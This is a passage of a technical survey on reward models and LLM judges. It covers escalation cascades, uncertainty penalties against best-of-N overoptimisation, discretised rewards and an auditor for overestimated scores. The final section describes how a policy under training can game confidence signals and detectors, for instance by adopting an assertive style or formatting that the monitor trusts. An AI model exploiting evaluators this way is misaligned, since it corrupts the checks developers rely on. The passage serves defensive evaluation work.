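A developer can have the reasoning layer escalate any input whose OOD score falls outside the range of the calibration cases, however confident the evaluator is. The layer can also send a small random sample of accepted verdicts for labelling. If the error rate among accepted verdicts rises from 3% to 10%, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 errors instead of 6. This sampling catches shifts that the OOD score misses, but only after the layer has accepted some wrong verdicts.

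### Planning for a harder mix of cases

A developer can also prepare for shift when training the component that routes each case. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that can judge with or without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding. On other tasks it helped little or even worsened the verdict by introducing irrelevant considerations, and it used several times as many tokens.

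Their method, RACER, trains a router that reads an embedding of the prompt and both responses and chooses the mode before either judgement takes place. An ordinary router would maximise average accuracy on the training cases while keeping average cost within a budget. RACER instead maximises accuracy for the worst mix of training cases within a set distance of the original mix, measured by KL divergence. In practice, it gives each case i a weight

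$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r - r_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where rᵢ is 1 if the router's choice led to a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, r̄ is the average, and a smaller τ prepares for a larger shift. If the verdict is correct in three of four cases, a τ of 1 raises the wrong one's share of the total weight from 25% to 48%. The router then trains as if cases like that one were nearly twice as common. RACER does the same for costs, giving more weight to expensive cases so that the budget also holds if they become more frequent.

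The researchers trained routers on data where reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as judging without it, and tested them on data where it used 4.7 times as many. The version that prepared only for higher token use consistently stayed within the budget, but its verdicts were less accurate than the ordinary router's. With a budget of four times the tokens needed to judge without reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter judge using RACER was right on 90.0% of cases across three unfamiliar benchmarks. With the best of three other routers, the judge was right on 88.9%, though it also used less of the budget.

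RACER's proofs show that its training problem has a unique solution and that the training steps converge to it, but they don't limit the share of wrong verdicts. The method only reweights cases in the training data, so it can prepare for more mathematics problems if the data already includes some, but not for court rulings if it includes none. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effective under moderate shifts and warn that preparing for very large ones makes the router use reasoning too rarely.

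### Sending uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning requires comparing so many responses that a reasoning judge would be too slow to handle them all, so Xu and colleagues built a cascade. Their distance-aware evaluator makes each comparison and estimates its uncertainty, u. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides instead. They escalate when u is high, rather than when the probability is near 0.5, because a stronger judge may make up for missing training data but can't settle a true tie.

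The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs with sending an equal number at random. It gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9–11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24–27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42–44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
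| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so comparing by number of calls overstates the advantage of sending it those pairs instead of random ones. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. The lead was therefore 1.5 percentage points for the same time, compared with 2.5 for the same number of calls.

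During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote four responses to each prompt. The system compared every pair and scored each response by its average lead over the other three. If DeepSeek-R1 preferred one response, the system set the preference probability close to 1, and if DeepSeek-R1 declared a tie, the system set it to 0.5. Sending 18% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. These differences may be too small to trust. When about 6% of comparisons were sent at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no help from DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that results vary by a point or two between training runs.

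### The JEV cascade

Because JEV writes no text, it costs less than 1% of what GPT-6 Astra does. In Li and colleagues' cascade, JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If its confidence is at least 0.9, the cascade accepts its verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 separate pairs, using a rule they had fixed before seeing any results on the held-out pairs.

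On 1,610 held-out pairs, the cascade escalated 31.5%, which included 85% of JEV's errors. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, 0.9 percentage points more than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. The researchers later tested the approach on two new sets of pairs on which JEV does poorly. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose a stricter threshold for each set, and the cascade had to escalate 74% of the remaining pairs.

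| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New: PPE Correctness (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| New: JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

A cascade can beat its stronger judge if the weaker one is confident and right about some cases that the stronger one gets wrong. That seems to have happened on RewardBench, but wrong labels may explain part of the advantage. In a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs, there were 29 on which exactly one of the two judges matched the label. A person who reviewed those 29 without knowing the labels or the verdicts sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. GPT-6 also ran at low reasoning effort, so it might have done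 better at a higher setting.

The threshold depends heavily on which labelled pairs are used to choose it. When the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so good results on RewardBench could hide poor results on JudgeBench. Similarly, an error guarantee for a mixed population can hold on average while the error rate is much higher for one kind of case.

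The rule for the first test accepted any threshold at which the cascade lost no more than two percentage points to the stronger judge on the labelled pairs. In simulations, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points on other pairs 40% to 50% of the time. For the new sets, the researchers required a lower confidence bound to stay above −2 points:

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

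Here d is 1 if only the cascade is right about a pair, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is s_d. If the cascade loses two of 100 pairs and gains none, the average is exactly −2 points, but the bound is −4.3, so this rule rejects the threshold. In the simulations, the rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%, and to below 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

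The formula gives too low a bound when the labelled pairs contain no differences, because the standard deviation and the bound are then both 0, even with only ten labels. With 100 pairs and no losses, an exact calculation still allows a loss on up to 3% of pairs. Ruling out a 2% loss rate would take 149 pairs without a loss.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the cascade depends on JEV having low confidence when it is wrong. Its confidence is a weaker guide to errors when writing style favours the wrong answer, with AUROC dropping from 0.84 to 0.76. On those misleading pairs, 17% of its verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 were wrong, compared with 5% on pairs written in a similar style. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have been one point less accurate than GPT-6 on the misleading pairs. Matching GPT-6 would have required a threshold of 0.99, which escalates 76% of the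 pairs.

No confidence threshold worked when the judges had to check long answers for invented facts without a reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of these answers and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, although both were over 90% confident on average. JEV's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence couldn't identify its errors, and escalating to GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, would have fixed few of them.

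### Errors that both judges share

Escalation can correct an error only if the weaker judge is unsure and the stronger judge gets the case right. If both are confident and wrong, the system accepts the weaker judge's verdict without a check. Escalating more verdicts doesn't help in such cases, because the stronger judge would repeat the mistake at extra cost.

JEV gave a confidence of 1 to 2,332 of the 4,850 benchmark items. It was right on 97.8% of those 2,332 items and wrong on about 51. Li and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 were right or wrong together on all but two of them, so escalating all 2,332 to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two errors. On JudgeBench, by contrast, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 was right on 60 of them, which is why escalation worked well there.

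Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. On HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the supplied evidence, the human reviewer examined 26 answers on which both judges disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them. A developer should therefore check a sample of shared errors by hand before concluding that the judges have a common weakness.

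Chow's rule accounts for shared errors if s is the stronger judge's accuracy on the cases in question. Suppose the weaker judge is right on 75% of a group of cases and the stronger one is right on 95%. At an error cost of 10, escalating saves 2.0 per case, which is more than the price of 0.5. Now suppose the stronger judge repeats 80% of the weaker judge's errors and makes no others. It is then right on 80% of the cases, so escalating saves 0.5 per case and only breaks even. If it repeats all the errors, escalating saves nothing and still costs 0.5 per case.

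Adding another judge of the same kind may not catch the first judge's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Li and colleagues report that a cascade replayed on that study's data saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. Catching shared errors takes outside information, as it does with an ensemble. A web search can provide some, though a judge can still misread the results.

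### Labelling escalated cases

When a stronger judge or a person decides an escalated case, the developer can use the verdict as a training label. Choosing cases to label because the current model is unsure about them is called active learning. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training their evaluator on the pairs that DeepSeek-R1 has judged or sending the most uncertain pairs to people. Such pairs would include new kinds of response that the policy has started to write and that the original training data lacks.

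The toy evaluator shows why a few such labels could be valuable. A typical training comparison added 0.25 to the information about the weight on z₂. B and a response at the origin differ by 3 along z₂, so comparing them adds 3² = 9, as much as 36 typical training comparisons. In the Bayesian linear head, one such label would reduce B's uncertainty from 0.59 to 0.51, and three would reduce it to 0.41.

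Real evaluators may benefit less. In Gleave and Irving's study, choosing pairs by an ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Labels for requests on which people disagree would mostly confirm the disagreement.

If the stronger judge provides the training labels, the evaluator learns that judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. The evaluator may become more accurate, but it will also share more errors with the stronger judge, so later escalations will correct fewer of its mistakes. Labels from people or from programs that check answers avoid this problem, so they are most useful on cases where the stronger judge is known to be weak.

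Escalated cases also never include the evaluator's confident mistakes, so the developer should label a random sample of the accepted verdicts too. Suppose the layer escalates 300 of 1,000 verdicts, and labels show that 90 of them were wrong. The developer also labels 50 of the 700 accepted verdicts and finds one error. Pooling the labels gives an error rate of 91 in 350, or 26%. But each label from the accepted group represents 14 verdicts, so the best estimate is 90 + 14 = 104 errors in 1,000, or 10.4%.

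Retraining changes how the evaluator's confidence relates to its accuracy, so the developer has to recalibrate the evaluator and choose the threshold again. Both steps need labeled cases that the evaluator didn't train on, because its confidence will be too high on cases it trained on.

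## Choosing among many candidates when the evaluator may be wrong

Because best-of-N favours overrated candidates, an evaluator's error rate on single verdicts poorly predicts its error rate on the candidates it selects. Suppose the evaluator overrates one response in a thousand so badly that the response beats every normal competitor. This flaw affects only 0.1% of single verdicts, but a batch of 512 candidates has a 40% chance of containing an overrated response, which then wins. The thresholds for accepting or escalating a verdict don't prevent this if the developer calibrated them on cases drawn without regard to their scores.

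Training has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as a stand-in for a true utility that nobody observes. Held-out pairs contain few of the responses that the policy will eventually produce as it is trained to maximise this stand-in, so the reward's high accuracy on those pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The usual remedy is pessimism. The reasoning layer first lowers each score according to how uncertain it is, and only then picks the highest.

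### Lower confidence bounds

If r is the score and u its uncertainty, the lower confidence bound is

$$r_{\mathrm{LCB}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,u(x,y)$$

where β sets the degree of caution. The table applies this to the toy evaluator, using the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty with β = 2, and compares it with a penalty of 0.01 times the squared Mahalanobis distance.

| Candidate | Score | Score − 2u | Score − 0.01d² |
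|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.70 | 2.96 |
| B | 3.3 | 2.12 | 2.58 |
| C | 33 | 21.2 | −39 |

The lower confidence bound ranks A above B, which is reasonable because B's small lead depends on a poorly measured weight. But C still ranks first by a wide margin, because its score and its uncertainty are both ten times B's.

A larger β doesn't reliably solve this. At β = 5.3, A beats C by 2.2 to 1.8, but a response at (0, 300) would beat both with a bound of 18. The bound keeps rising with length in that direction unless β exceeds 5.6. A penalty based on the squared distance grows faster than the score. From B to C, the score grows tenfold and the penalty grows a hundredfold, from 0.72 to 72.

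A penalty therefore has to grow faster than the error in the score. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting, in which true quality depends on some features of a response and the learned reward also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the penalty is proportional to distance along the irrelevant features and at least as steep as the reward's mistaken slope, the expected loss from choosing the wrong candidate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

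If z₂ were unrelated to quality in the toy evaluator, subtracting 1.1|z₂| would reduce the scores of B and C to 0 and leave A's at 3. But a developer rarely knows which features are irrelevant or how much weight they have in the reward. A squared penalty doesn't require that knowledge because it eventually exceeds any linear score, though the penalty's weight still determines how far out this happens.

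### Turning curiosity into caution

Yu and colleagues took their penalty from research on exploration. An agent that only repeats what has worked may never find a better strategy, so some developers give it a bonus for reaching new situations. One way to measure novelty, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output in situations the agent has visited, and its error tends to be large in situations unlike those. The agent receives this error as a bonus. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts the error from the score.

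The method also replaces the random network with part of the reward model. A predictor network P reads a prompt and response and learns to reproduce T, the reward model's hidden state after its tenth layer. The penalised score is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The predictor trained on responses that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the language model in the experiments, had written to problems from GSM8K's training set. This takes at most 5,000 examples and no labels for correctness. The researchers rescaled rewards and errors to the same spread and used λ as a mixing weight, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 the penalty alone. (The paper gives the default as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but its main GSM8K results match 0.8.)

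For each test problem, the language model wrote up to 512 responses, and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The predictor was not trained on MATH-500 or on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the accuracy in percent at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
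|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy at large N. The paper reports a 15.5% gain, but this is a relative figure comparing the method's best accuracy at any N with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. A developer who already knew the best N for the reward model would gain 3.3 points.

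On BigBench-Hard, choosing answers by the reward model's scores lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased. If the scores had merely been uninformative, this would have been like choosing at random, and accuracy would have stayed about the same. The drop shows that the highest scores went overwhelmingly to wrong answers. Adding the reward score to the penalty gave half the accuracy of the penalty alone. Pessimism depends on the reward being a useful guide wherever uncertainty is low, which was not true on these problems.

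The predictor never learned which answers were correct, so it is less obvious why the penalty alone did so well. Format seems to be part of the explanation. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer after a particular marker. In one example, the highest-reward response out of 1,000 ignored this instruction and was long and wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted responses. A simple program could do some of this filtering, but the paper's baselines don't include a format check.

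At a mixing weight of 0.8 and N = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor's target was the reward model's hidden state and 74.9% when it was a random network. Giving the predictor the same architecture as the reward model roughly halved its error on typical responses but lowered accuracy from 81–82% to 78–80%, probably because a very capable predictor also reproduces the hidden states of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them.

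All these results come from one language model with 3 billion parameters and from small reward models, which may be easier to exploit than large ones. The theory assumes that both true quality and the learned reward are linear, in which case ordinary best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. If the irrelevant features account for half of the reward's variance, best-of-N achieves about 71% of the possible improvement at every N. The theory therefore explains why choosing the candidate with the highest reward falls short of choosing the best one, but not why accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 71.5%.

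### Discarding uncertain candidates or penalising them

A developer can also discard uncertain candidates instead of lowering their scores. *RewardUQ* lists earlier studies that took each approach. In the toy evaluator, the distance threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate removes B and C. C's enormous score doesn't affect its removal, so the developer doesn't need to consider how fast a penalty grows.

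A filter treats every score within its threshold as fully reliable, so best-of-N will still favour the largest overestimates among the remaining candidates. The reasoning layer also needs a fallback for prompts where the filter removes every candidate. In reinforcement learning, penalising a response can make it less likely, whereas discarding it has no effect on the policy, which may keep producing similar responses.

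*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty approach outside language models, in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience. The agent can build a model of its environment from that data and practise inside the model, but the model may predict large rewards in situations the data doesn't cover. The MOPO method subtracts λu from each reward, where u is usually the disagreement within an ensemble. MOReL instead changes the simulated environment to discourage the agent from leaving familiar situations.

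A penalty that works for selection may be too weak for training. With a penalty of 0.01d², candidate A scores highest among the three toy candidates, but a policy isn't limited to those three. The penalised score peaks at 54, at an embedding of about (100, 6.9), which is 73 standard deviations from the average training response. A policy that could produce any embedding would therefore end up far outside the familiar region. Keeping the peak within three standard deviations would require a weight of about 0.24.

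A penalty can also cancel out during training. Many algorithms reinforce a response only if its reward is above the average for other responses to the same prompt. If the policy has drifted into an unfamiliar style, all its responses get a similar penalty, and subtracting the average reward removes it. A KL penalty added directly to the training loss doesn't cancel this way, but it restricts all changes to the policy, including good ones.

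### Making scores coarser

Reward models give different scores to equally good responses, and a policy can learn to exploit those differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah. Both are correct, since Farah won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

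Their method replaces scores with a few levels. It runs the reward model four times on each response with 2% dropout to estimate the standard deviation σ of its score. If the scores of responses i and j are independent and Gaussian, with means μᵢ and μⱼ, the probability that they differ by less than a tolerance Δ is

$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

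where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method groups responses so that every pair within a group has a probability above some minimum, such as 0.8. It then ranks the groups by their average score and uses the rank as the reward.

If the toy evaluator uses the Bayesian head's uncertainties instead of dropout's, and the tolerance is 1, this probability is 0.86 for A and B, so they form one group and B's lead of 0.3 disappears. C forms its own group and still ranks first, though by one level instead of 30 points. Coarser scores therefore remove the incentive to pursue tiny differences but don't stop best-of-N from choosing a greatly overrated response.

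To test whether this helps in training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. In the training data, 10% or 20% of the preference pairs favored hedging words such as "possibly", and the rest favored following instructions. At 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. With the coarser scores, it hedged much less and did not get worse at following instructions. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

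They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, testing each on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems at two strengths of KL penalty. Coarser scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers found no significant difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. One of the three runs had answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points. With only three runs per setting, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the method is safe.

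The method added about 15% to training time and doesn't require retraining the reward model. It does require choosing a suitable tolerance for each reward model, which the researchers did using 13 handwritten prompts.

### An auditor for overestimated rewards

A developer who can find out how selected candidates turned out can train a model to recognise overestimates. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for robot control in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. Their system generates a video of what each candidate sequence of movements would probably look like, and a reward model predicts the quality of the result from that video. They also ran every candidate in a simulator, which gave a reference value on the same 0-to-1 scale.

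The auditor learns to predict when the reward model overestimates a video's quality, defined as a predicted value of at least 0.58, a reference value of at most 0.42, and a gap of at least 0.20 between them. Its inputs include the reward model's predictions for five aspects of quality, their uncertainty, and basic measures of the video. The auditor focuses on these overestimates because selection favours them, whereas a probe for correctness would have to learn about every kind of error.

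The system chooses among an existing movement sequence and four alternatives. It switches to the highest-scoring alternative if its predicted lead over the existing sequence is more than 0.15 and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.5. Otherwise it keeps the existing sequence, a safe fallback that ordinary best-of-N lacks.

The table shows results from 384 test situations. "Better" and "worse" count replacements whose reference value was above or below that of the existing sequence, and the last column averages the reference value over all 384 choices.

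| Rule | Replaced | Better | Worse | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4444 |
| Highest score | 310 | 91 | 219 | 0.4603 |
| Highest score with required lead | 186 | 65 | 121 | 0.4587 |
| Required lead and auditor | 111 | 52 | 59 | 0.4602 |

Among the 310 sequences that won on score, the auditor detected serious overestimates with an AUROC of 0.77. These are the right sequences to test on because the system would otherwise accept them, but only 23 were serious overestimates, so the AUROC is imprecise. With acceptances fixed at 111 of the 310, choosing by the auditor's risk score gave 58 improvements, compared with 47 by predicted lead and about 33 at random.

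Kong and colleagues then trained robot policies to imitate the selected sequences. The policies succeeded at 73.3% of tasks after training on the existing sequences, 74.8% with the required lead, and 76.3% with both the required lead and the auditor. The improvement from adding the auditor appeared in all three training runs, but the policies did slightly worse on one of the four groups of tasks.

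### What caution costs

Every rule that rejects unfamiliar candidates will reject some good ones. In the robot experiment, adding the auditor prevented 62 harmful replacements but also blocked 13 beneficial ones. But the average value barely changed, and it was no higher than when choosing by the highest score alone. The blocked improvements may have been larger than the typical harm avoided. The trained policies still benefited, perhaps because bad examples harm imitation more than one would expect from the average value.

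Whether to reject an unfamiliar candidate depends on the probability that its high score is correct. Suppose C is either as good as its score of 33 or worth nothing, while A is reliably worth 3. C then has the higher expected value if its score has more than about a 9% chance of being correct. If a failure had a value of -10 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to about 30%. Choosing by a lower confidence bound skips this calculation and can rule out a gamble worth taking. Caution is most justified when failures would do serious harm or when high scores on unfamiliar candidates have usually turned out to be wrong.

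Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for being too cautious. That method keeps the distribution of selected responses close to what the language model normally writes, which restricts all unusual responses alike, including those that deserve their high scores. Penalising each response separately is more flexible, but the predictor's error also rises when a correct solution uses an unusual approach. The mixing weight that worked best for them on GSM8K could therefore be a poor choice for a task where the best answers are original.

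Before accepting or discarding C, the reasoning layer can compare the highest-scoring candidate with the one that wins after the penalty, and ask a stronger judge or a person only when they differ. This takes at most one extra judgement per prompt, however many candidates there are, and occasionally saves a good response that the penalty would have rejected. It is less practical in reinforcement learning, where there are so many prompts that a developer may be able to check only a sample.

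### When the confidence signal becomes a target

Without an uncertainty penalty in the objective, the candidates most likely to be selected are those whose estimated reward is too high. Adding the penalty favours candidates whose estimated uncertainty is also too low.

In the opening example, one response in a thousand was badly overrated. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these, leaving one in 100,000. A batch of 512 then has a 0.5% chance of containing an undetected one, so the detector makes best-of-N much safer. But a training run that produces a million responses would include about ten. Each gets a high reward, which makes similar responses more likely, and these may also escape detection. After training, the detector could miss most of the policy's overrated responses, even though it would still catch 99% of those from the original policy.

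How a policy learns to exploit a confidence signal depends on the signal. With an ensemble, the policy can drift towards responses that all the members overrate. With a predictor network, it can learn to use conventional wording and correct formatting, whether or not the answer is right. With a judge's stated confidence, it can learn an assertive style that leads the judge to state high confidence. In each case, the signal may appear to improve during training while becoming less informative.

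An uncertainty signal that worked before optimisation may fail after it. A developer should therefore label a sample of the candidates that win under the penalised score, including some with low reported uncertainty, and compare their true quality with that of winners chosen from fewer candidates or earlier in training. If the penalised score keeps rising while true quality falls, the penalty no longer screens out the candidates that the evaluator overrates. The developer should repeat this check after increasing the number of candidates, changing the penalty's weight or training the policy further.

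It also helps to monitor training with a signal that isn't part of the objective. If the distance from familiar responses is part of the reward, a low distance late in training may only show that the policy has learned to keep it low. A separate signal is more reliable, but it can still fail if it misses the same problems as the first. Fresh labels avoid that problem but have to be collected again as the candidates change. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new feedback from real executions their auditor would need when that happens.
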